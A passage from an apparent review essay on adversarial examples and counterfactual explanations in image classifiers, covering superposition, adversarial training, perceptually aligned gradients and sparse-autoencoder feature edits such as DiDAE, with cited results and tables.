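The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the superposition account. Widening the layer hardly improved accuracy under attack, even when there was a dimension for every class. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with width, and Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. The figures also show that overlap between the class directions is not what keeps these networks vulnerable. Features could still interfere in earlier layers, or the network could be using fragile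 patterns in the images. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### Why attacks transfer

Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were designed for. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features. They trained five types of network on the images with fixed wrong labels, and the original attacks more often fooled the types that learned more from these images.

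According to the superposition account, an attack transfers when two networks arrange their features the same way. The best perturbation depends only on the angles between feature directions, so rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change which perturbation is best. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangements by varying the correlations in their artificial data. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks developed nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

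The four-class example shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose a second network puts class 1 opposite class 4, and class 2 opposite class 3. Its hidden vector for the original input is (x₁ − x₄, x₂ − x₃), or (0.3, 0.1). After the adversarial change, the vector is still (0.3, 0.1), because the changes to the inputs cancel. The real change moves it to (0.19, 0.21), and the second network also outputs "class 2".

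The best attack on this second network has the direction (−1, 1, −1, 1). Averaging it with the first network's (−1, 1, 1, −1) gives (−1, 1, 0, 0), the direction of the real change. This may partly explain why recognisable shapes emerge when researchers average perturbations from several image networks. The parts that exploit one network's overlaps would tend to cancel, leaving the parts that are evidence for the new class.

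Transfer therefore cannot show which explanation is right. Crawford and colleagues interpret a strong reaction from retrained copies as a sign that the attack changed useful patterns in the image. But if the data led all the copies to the same arrangement of features, they would also share the same interference and react in the same way. Bender and colleagues' proposed test of counterfactual edits has the same limit.

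### Why a network can learn from wrong labels

The mislabelled images seem to be evidence for non-robust features, since a new network trained on them must have learned something useful. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric alternative, in which a network's decision boundary runs very close to the manifold of real images and bends slightly to one side or the other, depending on the class. The perturbed images lie just across that boundary. A new network that learns to separate them by their wrong labels ends up with a boundary that also classifies the original images correctly.

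Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations teach a new network because they activate combinations of useful features, although these features interfere with one another. The four-class example supports this for random labels. Attacks towards class 2 can start from any of the other three classes. If all three are equally common and the attacks have equal length, their effects on inputs 1 and 3 cancel on average, while input 2 rises and input 4 falls. A new network could learn from this, without any hidden pattern, that a high second input means class 2, which is correct.

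The version with fixed wrong labels is harder to explain by overlapping features. In the four-class task, if every example labelled "class 2" came from class 1, its first input would usually still be the largest. A new network would probably learn to associate a high first input with class 2, and would then get ordinary inputs wrong. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained did much better than that. Superposition could still explain their results, because photographs contain far more features than the four-class task, but the explanation would need more than the overlaps alone.

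The two accounts also overlap in their definitions. In the four-class task, the network compares classes 1 and 2 by calculating (x₁ − x₂) + (x₄ − x₃). The first part is the correct comparison, and the second is interference. The sum still tends to be higher for class 1, so it is useful. An attacker can change the sum faster than its first part, so perturbations of some sizes would reverse the sum but not the correct comparison. For those sizes, the sum meets the definition of a non-robust feature, even though superposition produced it and the data contain no faint pattern. Ilyas and colleagues recognised that their definition allows such combinations, but argued that their experiments ruled them out, because otherwise a network trained on the perturbed images would not have generalised. The random-label calculation above weakens that argument, but the result with fixed labels still supports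 it.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A test has to vary the patterns in the data and the amount of superposition separately. Researchers could do this with the artificial task by adding an input whose value is always small but perfectly predicts the class, while the true class still depends only on the original numbers. They would then train some networks with enough hidden dimensions to give each input its own, and others with too few.

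| Data | Enough dimensions | Too few dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No faint pattern | Neither explanation predicts adversarial examples | Superposition predicts them |
| Faint pattern added | Non-robust features predict them | Both predict them |

Stevinson and colleagues have tested the top row, and their results match the predictions. The lower left cell matters most for Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. If a network with room for every feature still relied on the faint input, a small change to that input could flip the answer without any superposition. The upper right cell allows a test in the other direction, because its data contain no faint pattern. Researchers could attack a compressed network, give the altered inputs fixed wrong labels, and train a new network on them. If the new network classified ordinary inputs well, superposition would be enough to explain the most surprising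 result Ilyas and colleagues reported. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues reports this experiment.

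## Do the two converge in adversarially trained networks?

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small perturbations, so an attacker usually has to make a larger change to alter its answer. On photographs, that change often looks like a feature of the new class, so the result of an ordinary attack can resemble a counterfactual explanation. In Gorton and Lewis's small models, adversarial training also reduced superposition.

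### Attacks that add visible features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, first noticed that the gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks look different. They coloured each pixel according to how strongly it affected the loss. The pictures looked like noise for standard networks, but followed the edges and outlines of the object for adversarially trained ones. Researchers now call gradients that follow the object in this way perceptually aligned gradients.

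Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with limits far above those they had used in training. They raised the limit on L2 distance from 0.314 to 4.7 for CIFAR-10 and from 1 to 40 for a reduced ImageNet. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks often produced images that looked like members of another class. Attacks on standard networks with the same limits produced noisy versions of the originals, so the size of the change does not explain the difference. They note that changes this large can truly change an image's class. If the network's new label is then correct, the result is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition.

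In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the effect to generate and edit images. To make a picture of a given class, they sampled a blurry random image with the same average pixel values and correlations as that class, then ran PGD to raise the class's score. They used one robust ResNet-50 per dataset and no image generator. The same procedure also filled in missing parts of photographs, turned sketches into realistic animals, and turned horses into zebras. The ImageNet network that produced these pictures classified only 45% of ordinary images correctly.

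Their quality scores suggest that the pictures were still partly adversarial. They scored 259 on the Inception score, which rewards images that a separate classifier labels confidently, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a dedicated image generator. But they scored much worse than BigGAN, 36.0 against 7.4, on a measure of how closely the images as a group resemble real ones, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to the classifier used to compute the Inception score. A picture that looks like a zebra may therefore get some of its score from patterns that people do not notice.

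The method also failed to give meaningful results for one robust classifier of horses and zebras, which seems to have relied on the background instead of the animal. This is a failure if the goal is a picture of a zebra, but an engineer studying what the classifier uses would learn something important from it.

### Matching a hidden representation

The change extends to the hidden layers. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) repeated the kind of search that Sabour and colleagues had used to give an image of a car activations similar to those of a dog. They altered one photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer matched those of a second. The altered photograph still looked like the original when the network was a standard ResNet-50, but it came to resemble the second photograph when the network was a robust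 ResNet-50, whichever photograph the search started from. The resemblance also appeared for images of classes absent from the training data.

Robustness within the training limit does not fully explain this result, because a change slightly above that limit might have been enough to imitate the second photograph. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by restricting how much the first photograph could be changed. The standard network's activations came close to the target after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the permitted change was much larger than any in training.

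They could also make a recognisable feature, such as stripes, appear in many different images by changing each image to raise a single activation in the robust network's last hidden layer. Adversarial training therefore seems to produce more of the clearly meaningful neurons that Browne and Swift wanted for their explanations.

These results suggest that an attack and a counterfactual edit should change hidden representations more similarly in a robust network than in a standard one, because only images that look like a dog seem to produce the activations of a typical dog in a robust network. Engstrom and colleagues did not compare an attack with an edit on the same image, so this remains a prediction.

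### Why the gradients become readable

An artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues shows one reason. Each input has 1,601 numbers. The first is 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each of the others averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless for predicting the class by itself. A standard linear classifier combines these 1,600 weak numbers and is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change every number by 0.2 can reverse all the weak averages, which reduces accuracy to below 1%.

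Adversarial training gives the weak numbers no weight. The classifier then relies on the first number alone and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so the gradient now points only along the first number. The smallest change that flips the answer is a large change to that number, which a person can easily see.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general explanation based on the data manifold. They divide the gradient g at an image into a part along the manifold, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. A small change u moves the score by about g · u. If u is random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change in the score is σ²‖g‖². The part of the noise that leaves the manifold contributes σ²‖g_off‖². Its share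 is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

This is also the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. For small noise, a network ignores changes that leave the manifold if and only if its gradient lies along the manifold. If the gradient is (1, 3) and only the first component lies along the manifold, 90% of the squared length points off the manifold. If training reduces the 3 to 0.1, the share falls to about 1%, and a gradient attack will move the image towards other realistic images.

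Robust training would reduce the off-manifold part, g_off, in particular because the network can classify the training images without it. A simple form of robust training adds the penalty λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖² to the loss, which penalizes sensitivity equally in all directions. Telling the classes apart requires some sensitivity along the manifold, so reducing g_on eventually raises the classification loss, while reducing g_off need not.

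A gradient along the manifold could still highlight an irrelevant background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of an image that carries information about its class, from the distractor, which is independent of the class. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely in the signal, and they propose that robust networks approximate this classifier. To test this, they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for a robust network.

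Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this pattern, but their measurements support it. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods at increasing strengths and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. The networks' gradients also became more similar to the changes a diffusion model would make to an image to make it more typical of its class. They measured this similarity with another network's activations and did not ask people to judge it.

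Randomised smoothing also produces readable gradients, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* This method makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input.

The two explanations cover different parts of the change. Removing a network's sensitivity off the manifold doesn't reduce its accuracy on realistic images. Ignoring the weak numbers in Tsipras's task does reduce accuracy, from over 99% to 95%, because they carry information about the class. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that photographs contain many such patterns, part of what makes a network's gradients readable also lowers its accuracy.

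### Training for readable gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked the converse question. They trained networks to have readable gradients without showing them any perturbed images, and then attacked them. Their training minimises

L(x, y) + λ Σₜ (1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), gₜ(x))),

where fₜ is the score for class t and the sum covers all classes. The direction gₜ(x) should make the image x look more like class t. In the simplest version, it points from x to one arbitrary training image of that class. In the best version, it comes from a diffusion model. They subtracted the change that makes x more typical of images in general from the change that makes it more typical of class t.

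The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The L2 attack could change an image by up to 0.5, and the L∞ attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under L2 attack | Under L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
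| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Readable gradients thus brought much of the robustness of adversarial training, and a larger λ made the changes more readable and the network more robust. However, the second row fits poorly with the idea that robustness depends on agreement with human perception. A direction towards one arbitrary picture of a dog only crudely captures what makes an image look like a dog, yet using such directions gave most of the L2 robustness. Perhaps a network becomes more robust whenever its gradients point consistently towards real images, whether or not people would choose the same direction.

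### Counterfactuals from robust networks

If attacks on a robust network are readable, researchers can use them to explain that network. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) is an early source for this idea. Altmeyer and colleagues cite it for the finding that counterfactual explanations tend to be more meaningful when the model is more robust. Boreiko and colleagues (2022) also worked with robust classifiers in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, searching for changes confined to a small part of the picture.

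A recent attack makes the overlap explicit. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack that concentrates its changes in a few compact regions. It covers the image with overlapping windows and adds this penalty to the usual loss:

Σ_b (1 − exp(−‖δ_b‖² / 2σ²)),

where δ_b is the part of the perturbation inside window b. As σ shrinks during the search, a window costs almost 1 if the attack changes anything in it, and 0 otherwise. For ImageNet, the windows were 16 pixels wide and 2 pixels apart.

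The attack could make standard networks classify a chickadee as a "vacuum" by changing patches that mean nothing to a person. On two robust ImageNet networks, it added parts of the target class to the picture, and Heshmati and colleagues offer these results as counterfactual explanations. When the target was "snail", the edits differed between the two robust networks, which could reflect differences in the features each network uses to recognize a snail. The evidence consists of two photographs that the researchers judged by eye. Still, the same attack produced readable changes on the robust networks and unreadable ones on the standard networks, so whether its output explains anything depends on the network as well as the attack's design.

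Altmeyer and colleagues' counterfactual training, from January 2026, builds the connection into the network from the start. Leaving out a term that keeps the scores from growing too large, the training minimises

L(x, y) + λ₁ (f₊(x_c) − f₊(x₊)) + λ₂ L(x_a, y).

Here f₊ is the score for the target class, x_c is a mature counterfactual for that class and x₊ is a real member of it. The second term lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real example's score, until the counterfactuals resemble real examples closely enough for the two effects to balance. The third term uses x_a, a point from earlier in the same search, as an adversarial example with its original label. The program takes the last point at which every input variable has changed by less than a set limit. This point may not fool the network, so many of these "adversarial examples" would not meet Freiesleben's definition.

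The tests used small networks and nine datasets, of which only MNIST contained images. Compared with standard training, the method reduced the distance between counterfactuals and real members of the target class by 15.6% on average. The reduction was 58.9% for an artificial dataset of concentric circles but only 6.4% for MNIST, where a second measure of realism showed no reliable change. On the real-world data, the networks also withstood FGSM and PGD attacks much better.

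The most relevant result is that each of the two added training terms, used alone, provided some of the benefit of the other. The counterfactual term made the networks more robust, and the adversarial term made the counterfactuals more realistic on most datasets. But realistic counterfactuals were sometimes harder to find. On the Adult income data, the share of searches that reached the target class fell from 99% to 68%. On MNIST, when the researchers kept the top and bottom rows of pixels fixed, the changes became 35% larger, which they attribute partly to the small adversarial changes available in the standard network.

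### Where attacks and explanations still differ

The convergence is incomplete, because robust networks still have ordinary adversarial examples. Tsipras and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. It classified 79.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 41.9% under attack with the same limit. A barely visible change therefore turned a correct answer into a wrong one for about 38% of the images. Heshmati and colleagues used two ImageNet networks that rank highly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and these classify 58.2% and 59.6% of images correctly under attack. For many images, the closest input with a different label is probably still adversarial, while the readable pictures come from searches that may go much further from the original image.

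A readable change can also leave the true label unchanged. Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that a small perturbation can reverse, but a bold watermark is not one of them. If Delzer and Bender had adversarially trained a network on their watermarked faces, an attack might have made the watermark bolder without changing the expression.

A robust network is also a different network from the standard one, so an engineer who trains a robust copy of a classifier to obtain readable counterfactuals will learn about the copy rather than the original. If the original relies on faint patterns, the copy's explanations will leave them out, because adversarial training suppressed them. Zaher and colleagues distinguish their explanations of standard classifiers from research that explains robust ones.

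Replacing the standard network with the robust one would solve this problem but would usually reduce accuracy. In the experiment with changes of up to 8/255, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 92.2% to 79.6%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this loss can be unavoidable. In their artificial task, any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. The proof applies only to data of that form, and people seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly. In practice, accuracy on ordinary images sometimes improves. Adversarial training improved it on MNIST when there were few training images, and Ganz and colleagues' diffusion-based training raised a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 85.8%.

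### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also be too robust, so that its prediction stays the same when a change to the input alters the true label. Researchers call this failure excessive invariance. It is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which the prediction changes but the true label does not.

| | Network's answer stays the same | Network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Appropriate robustness | Adversarial example |
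| **True label changes** | Excessive invariance | Correct response to a real change |

Adversarial training can cause this error directly, because it assigns the original label to every input within the permitted distance. Suppose that closing the loop of a handwritten 5 is a change of L2 length 6 and produces a real 6. If the training limit is 7, that 6 may be used in training with the label "5". Lowering the limit to 5 avoids this mistake but leaves the network untrained against speckle of length 7, which people might easily ignore, so no single limit is right for both changes.

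*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with small changes that altered a digit's class according to human labellers, but that robust networks ignored. Srinivas and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they made robust training very strong. Their networks became less sensitive to changes along the data manifold, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients also became less readable again, so more robustness does not always bring better explanations.

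A counterfactual search cannot reveal this error by itself, because it continues until the network's answer changes. On an excessively invariant network, it could pass through an image that people would read as a 6 and stop only at an exaggerated 6. The result would correctly show a change that alters the network's answer, but a person who used it to judge how handwritten digits differ would overestimate how much a 5 has to change to become a 6.

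Excessive invariance also occurs in hidden layers. Two images are metamers for a layer if they produce the same activations there, even when people see different things. The car image altered to match a dog image's activations is an example of both errors. Its activations are very different from those of the original car image, which looks the same to people, and almost the same as those of the dog image, which looks completely different.

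Engstrom and colleagues' robust networks did better on this test, since images with matching activations also looked similar, though not identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested such matched inputs, called metamers, on human listeners and viewers. People often could not recognise metamers made from the late layers of standard networks. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise but did not eliminate the difference between people and networks. Even a robust network's hidden layers can therefore have matching activations for two inputs that people perceive differently.

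## Can a counterfactual be stated in the network's own features?

Browne and Swift's hypothetical hubcap explanation required hidden units with clear meanings, and in 2020 they knew of few such units. Sparse autoencoders now provide thousands of feature directions, many of which people can name. If the names are right, an engineer could say, "If the feature for blue feathers had been less active, the network would not have answered 'blue jay'."

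Producing such a statement takes four steps. The engineer first learns a dictionary of directions vₖ for one layer. For an input with activation vector h, the coefficient cₖ measures how strongly each feature is active. Next, the engineer changes one coefficient to c′ₖ, which moves the activations to

h′ = h + (c′ₖ − cₖ)vₖ.

Then either the later layers compute a label from h′, or an image generator turns h′ into a picture for the classifier to label. The last step is to check whether the label changed.

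A changed label is weak evidence by itself. If the score is linear in h, with weights w, the edit changes the score by (c′ₖ − cₖ)(w · vₖ), so a large enough edit along any direction not perpendicular to w can change the label.

### Editing features inside a vision transformer

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edited features without producing a new picture. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image network. They also trained a linear classifier, which recognised 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found a feature that also responded to blue feathers in other photographs. When they suppressed this feature, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the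 blue.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ always differs slightly from h, and this error could change the label by itself. Stevens and colleagues therefore computed an edited reconstruction ĥ′ and passed h + (ĥ′ − ĥ) to the rest of the network. This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so any change in the label must come from the edit.

In the same study, suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the prediction from "tropical kingbird" to "gray kingbird", and suppressing one for a black necklace changed it from "Canada warbler" to "Wilson's warbler". Another experiment used DINOv2, an image network trained without text, with a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature everywhere changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" or "water" and hardly affected the rest. The study takes the small effect on other patches as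 a sign that the features are independent, but this effect is partly automatic, because lowering a feature changes little where it was barely active.

The evidence is individual pictures, not success rates, and people have to find the features by hand. A feature's name can also be wrong if it is based on only a few pictures. One DINOv2 feature responded to photographs of Brazil, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly showed lamps.

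### Turning the edited feature into a picture

DiDAE, the method from the 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues, generates pictures that show the effect of editing an encoder's representation. A frozen pretrained encoder such as CLIP converts a photograph into a vector z. DiDAE edits one coefficient of z, and a diffusion model generates a picture from the edited vector. Since z does not determine every detail, before the edit DiDAE works backwards from the photograph to find the noise from which the diffusion model would reproduce it. Generating the edited picture from the same noise preserves much of the pose, layout and texture.

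The dictionary can come from a sparse autoencoder, from labelled images, or from the directions in which the vectors vary most. DiDAE records each coefficient's lowest and highest values on a set of validation images, and every edit sets the coefficient to one of these two values. DiDAE needs no gradient search.

To explain a separate classifier, DiDAE fits a linear score P(z) = w · z + b that imitates it. Suppose P is 2 for some photograph, the label changes at 0, and raising a feature by one unit lowers P by 0.5. The feature's value must therefore rise by 4 to change the label. If it is now 1 and its highest recorded value is 4, it can rise by only 3 and the label stays the same. If the highest recorded value is 6, DiDAE raises it all the way to 6, an increase of 5, although 4 would have been enough. Freiesleben's definition requires a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different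 label, so DiDAE's result usually doesn't meet it.

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with SCE, their earlier gradient-based method. In the table, confirmed changes are the share of images for which the edit changed the labels given by both the classifier and an independently trained imitation of it. Diversity is 0% if two edits of the same image change it in the same way, and 100% if the changes are at right angles. Sparsity is 100% if an edit changes only one of two factors, such as hair colour but not sex.

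| Data | Method | Confirmed changes | Diversity | Sparsity | Edits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | SCE | 92.1% | 73.3% | 84.0% | 0.02 |
| Square | DiDAE | 81.9% | 66.1% | 75.5% | 47.8 |
| Faces, blond hair | SCE | 96.5% | 22.8% | 29.5% | 0.02 |
| Faces, blond hair | DiDAE | 58.9% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 14.3 |
| Breast-cancer tissue | SCE | 43.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.02 |
| Breast-cancer tissue | DiDAE | 58.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 0.35 |

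DiDAE is much faster than SCE, but it changed the label less often on faces. The face classifier relied on both hair colour and sex, so when DiDAE edited one, the other still favoured the original label. A failed edit can therefore suggest that neither feature determines the label alone. The diversity and sparsity scores for faces are somewhat biased towards DiDAE, because the network used to measure them learned from the same annotations as DiDAE's dictionary.

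On the tissue images, repairing the classifier with DiDAE's edits removed 35.0% of its errors on average, compared with 22.2% for SCE. DiDAE's figure varied widely across four runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and SCE's comes from a single run.

### Finding the features that change a decision

A dictionary may contain thousands of features, and looking at the most active ones does not show which of them a classifier uses. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from railway passenger cars. They used an existing dictionary of 6,144 automatically named CLIP features. The feature that dominated these photographs was "trains", which does not help tell the two classes apart.

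DiDAE instead ranks features by their effect on the classifier. It fits the linear imitation with a penalty that leaves only a few features in use. For each remaining feature and each photograph, it tests whether the permitted edit would change the imitation's label. If so, it generates the edited picture and runs it through the real classifier and the encoder. The edit counts as a verified flip if the real classifier's label changed and the feature's coefficient moved in the intended direction.

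Only four features produced verified flips for the railway classifier. The top feature was named "bin" but altered the body of the car, so the researchers accepted it as real evidence about the class. "Tracks" was second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti was third. Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified graffiti in 2023 as a spurious feature for freight cars, but the shortcut involving tracks was new.

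The name "tracks" was also misleading, because the generated pictures showed that the feature stood for a central view along a receding track rather than for rails anywhere in the image. Many of these pictures contained no railway car, yet the classifier labelled the empty track "freight car". Neither label is right for such a picture, so by Freiesleben's definition it is not an adversarial example. The edits also often rearranged the whole scene, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the track and how much from the missing car.

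The first author marked "tracks" as spurious, and the researchers then used counterfactual knowledge distillation to try to repair the classifier. Its average accuracy over four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because Bender and colleagues report that the original classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Classifying one more of those 28 freight cars correctly would raise the four-group average by about 0.9 percentage points, so a single photograph could account for the whole improvement.

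In a more convincing test, the researchers planted a shortcut by selecting training photographs in which fireboats had a water jet and lifeboats did not. DiDAE ranked the water jet first, and its edits made a jet appear or vanish while the boat stayed the same. After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on test images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. A classifier that had relied on the jet should improve in this way. However, the researchers selected the photographs using the dictionary's water-jet feature, so the test does not show whether DiDAE can find a shortcut that no single dictionary feature represents.

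The same test shows why it matters to verify flips with generated pictures. A feature named "hertfordshire" changed the linear imitation's label for 309 photographs, but only four of these were verified flips. The water jet feature changed the label for 444, of which 92 were verified. Counting only changes to the imitation's label would have ranked "hertfordshire" second.

The railway counterfactual is stated in features from a dictionary of CLIP's activations, but the classifier uses the activations of DINOv3, a different image network. The verified flips show that the classifier responds to the generated pictures, but not that it represents a receding track along any one direction in its own activations. The bird experiments edited the network's own features but produced no picture to check.

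### Readings that change when the meaning does not

A feature's coefficient is useful in an explanation only if it tracks the property the feature is named after. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that this link can be fragile in language models. Small changes to a text could alter many of the concepts a sparse autoencoder detected, even though the model's own activations still carried the text's general meaning. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the sets of most active features by about 30%.

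The synonyms did not switch any of the preselected individual features on or off, so individual features may be more stable than the whole set. Li and colleagues also checked only broad aspects of meaning, such as whether a headline was about business, so finer distinctions may have changed. Still, a shift in a coefficient does not prove that the corresponding property changed.

DiDAE's re-encoding step has this weakness because it confirms only that the coefficient moved in the right direction. Dictionary directions also overlap, so an edit along one can change the measured values of others. A person who compares the pictures from before and after the edit can catch some of these errors, as happened with "tracks".

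### Activations that no input produces

Even if a feature is named correctly, editing it can create activations that no natural input would produce, as raising the hubcap neuron alone might. Such an edit is in effect an adversarial perturbation of the hidden layer, and the later layers' output may reveal little about how the network works on real inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a small network that turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (3, 0, 3) for the input 3. If an experimenter runs the network on 1 but replaces the activations' component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from the run on 3, the activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, as if this direction carried the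 input's value.

Yet the network uses neither half of that direction. The first activation varies with the input but never affects the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0 on real inputs. Copying along the combined direction makes variation in the first switch on the second. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is somewhat artificial in this example, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer would swap the roles of the misleading direction and the one the network uses.

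They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Copying activations along a learned direction among the neurons of one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying all of these neurons' activations strengthened it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%, although removing an inert part should have made little difference. Another direction, in the model's main stream of activations, passed this test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

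Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common editing methods often produce unnatural activations. They measured this for sparse autoencoders' reconstructions, learned directions, and edits that add the difference between two averages. In one of their artificial examples, class A inputs produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three neurons, and the network outputs "A" if any of them is active. The third neuron is inactive for all four kinds of input.

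The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the answer to "A", but only by activating the third neuron. The edit moves the activations in exactly the direction from the class B average to the class A average, but the network reaches its answer in a way it never does for a real member of class A.

Grant and colleagues call unnatural activations harmless when the difference from natural ones does not affect later layers, though whether they are harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. An edit that seems harmless with one input can change the network's answer in another context, so testing it on a single photograph is not enough.

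### Keeping edits within natural limits

DiDAE's limits on edit size prevent extreme values of a single coefficient, but they do not guarantee that the coefficients form a natural combination. Suppose that natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each number is within its natural range. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their limits apply only to the edited coefficient, not the whole vector.

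Researchers could instead move the edited vector to the nearest mixture of real class A activations. In the four-input example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three neurons, so the misleading change of answer disappears. But the correction can also remove changes that should be kept. The same edit to the other class B input changes the answer through the first neuron, which is also active for one kind of real class A input. Correcting that vector gives the same mixture, so this change disappears too.

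Grant and colleagues also trained edits to stay close to the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In an artificial task, this reduced the measured difference from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while the edits still produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time. They caution that reducing this difference lowers the risk of activating unused parts of the network but does not rule it out.

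Generating a picture avoids the problem inside the classifier, because the classifier then computes all its activations from an image in the usual way. The picture may still be unrealistic or contain unintended changes. An edit can also fail even though the feature matters, for example if the classifier depends on a fine texture that the diffusion model cannot reproduce. A verified flip is therefore stronger evidence that the classifier uses a feature than a failed flip is that it does not.

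### When a part has more effect than the whole

Researchers can compare the effect of editing a network's activations along one direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose copying the whole vector from a real input as the reference, since this involves no learned direction. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular components add up to the effect of the whole. So if copying the whole vector raises a score by 1 and copying only the component along one direction raises it by 3, the remaining components must together lower it by 2. The larger effect does not mean that the direction isolates the concept better.

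In a test with film reviews, a learned direction in the last activations of a small language model had 2.98 times the effect of copying the whole vector. The direction's training had rewarded ever larger effects. Across fourteen models, directions trained instead to match the whole vector's effect came close to it. In another test sentence, a direction learned at the word "very" had about half the effect of replacing the entire input, although copying all the activations at that word had almost no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating such a result as evidence that the network uses that location. The question is not fully settled, since Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply to Makelov's group that such effects can still be meaningful.

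Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations rather than to change answers, so their training does not favour exaggerated effects in this way. But searching a large dictionary for the features that flip the most labels could favour such effects again. For the blue jay, a suitable comparison would be to copy in the activations from a real photograph of a Clark's nutcracker.

### What the evidence has to include

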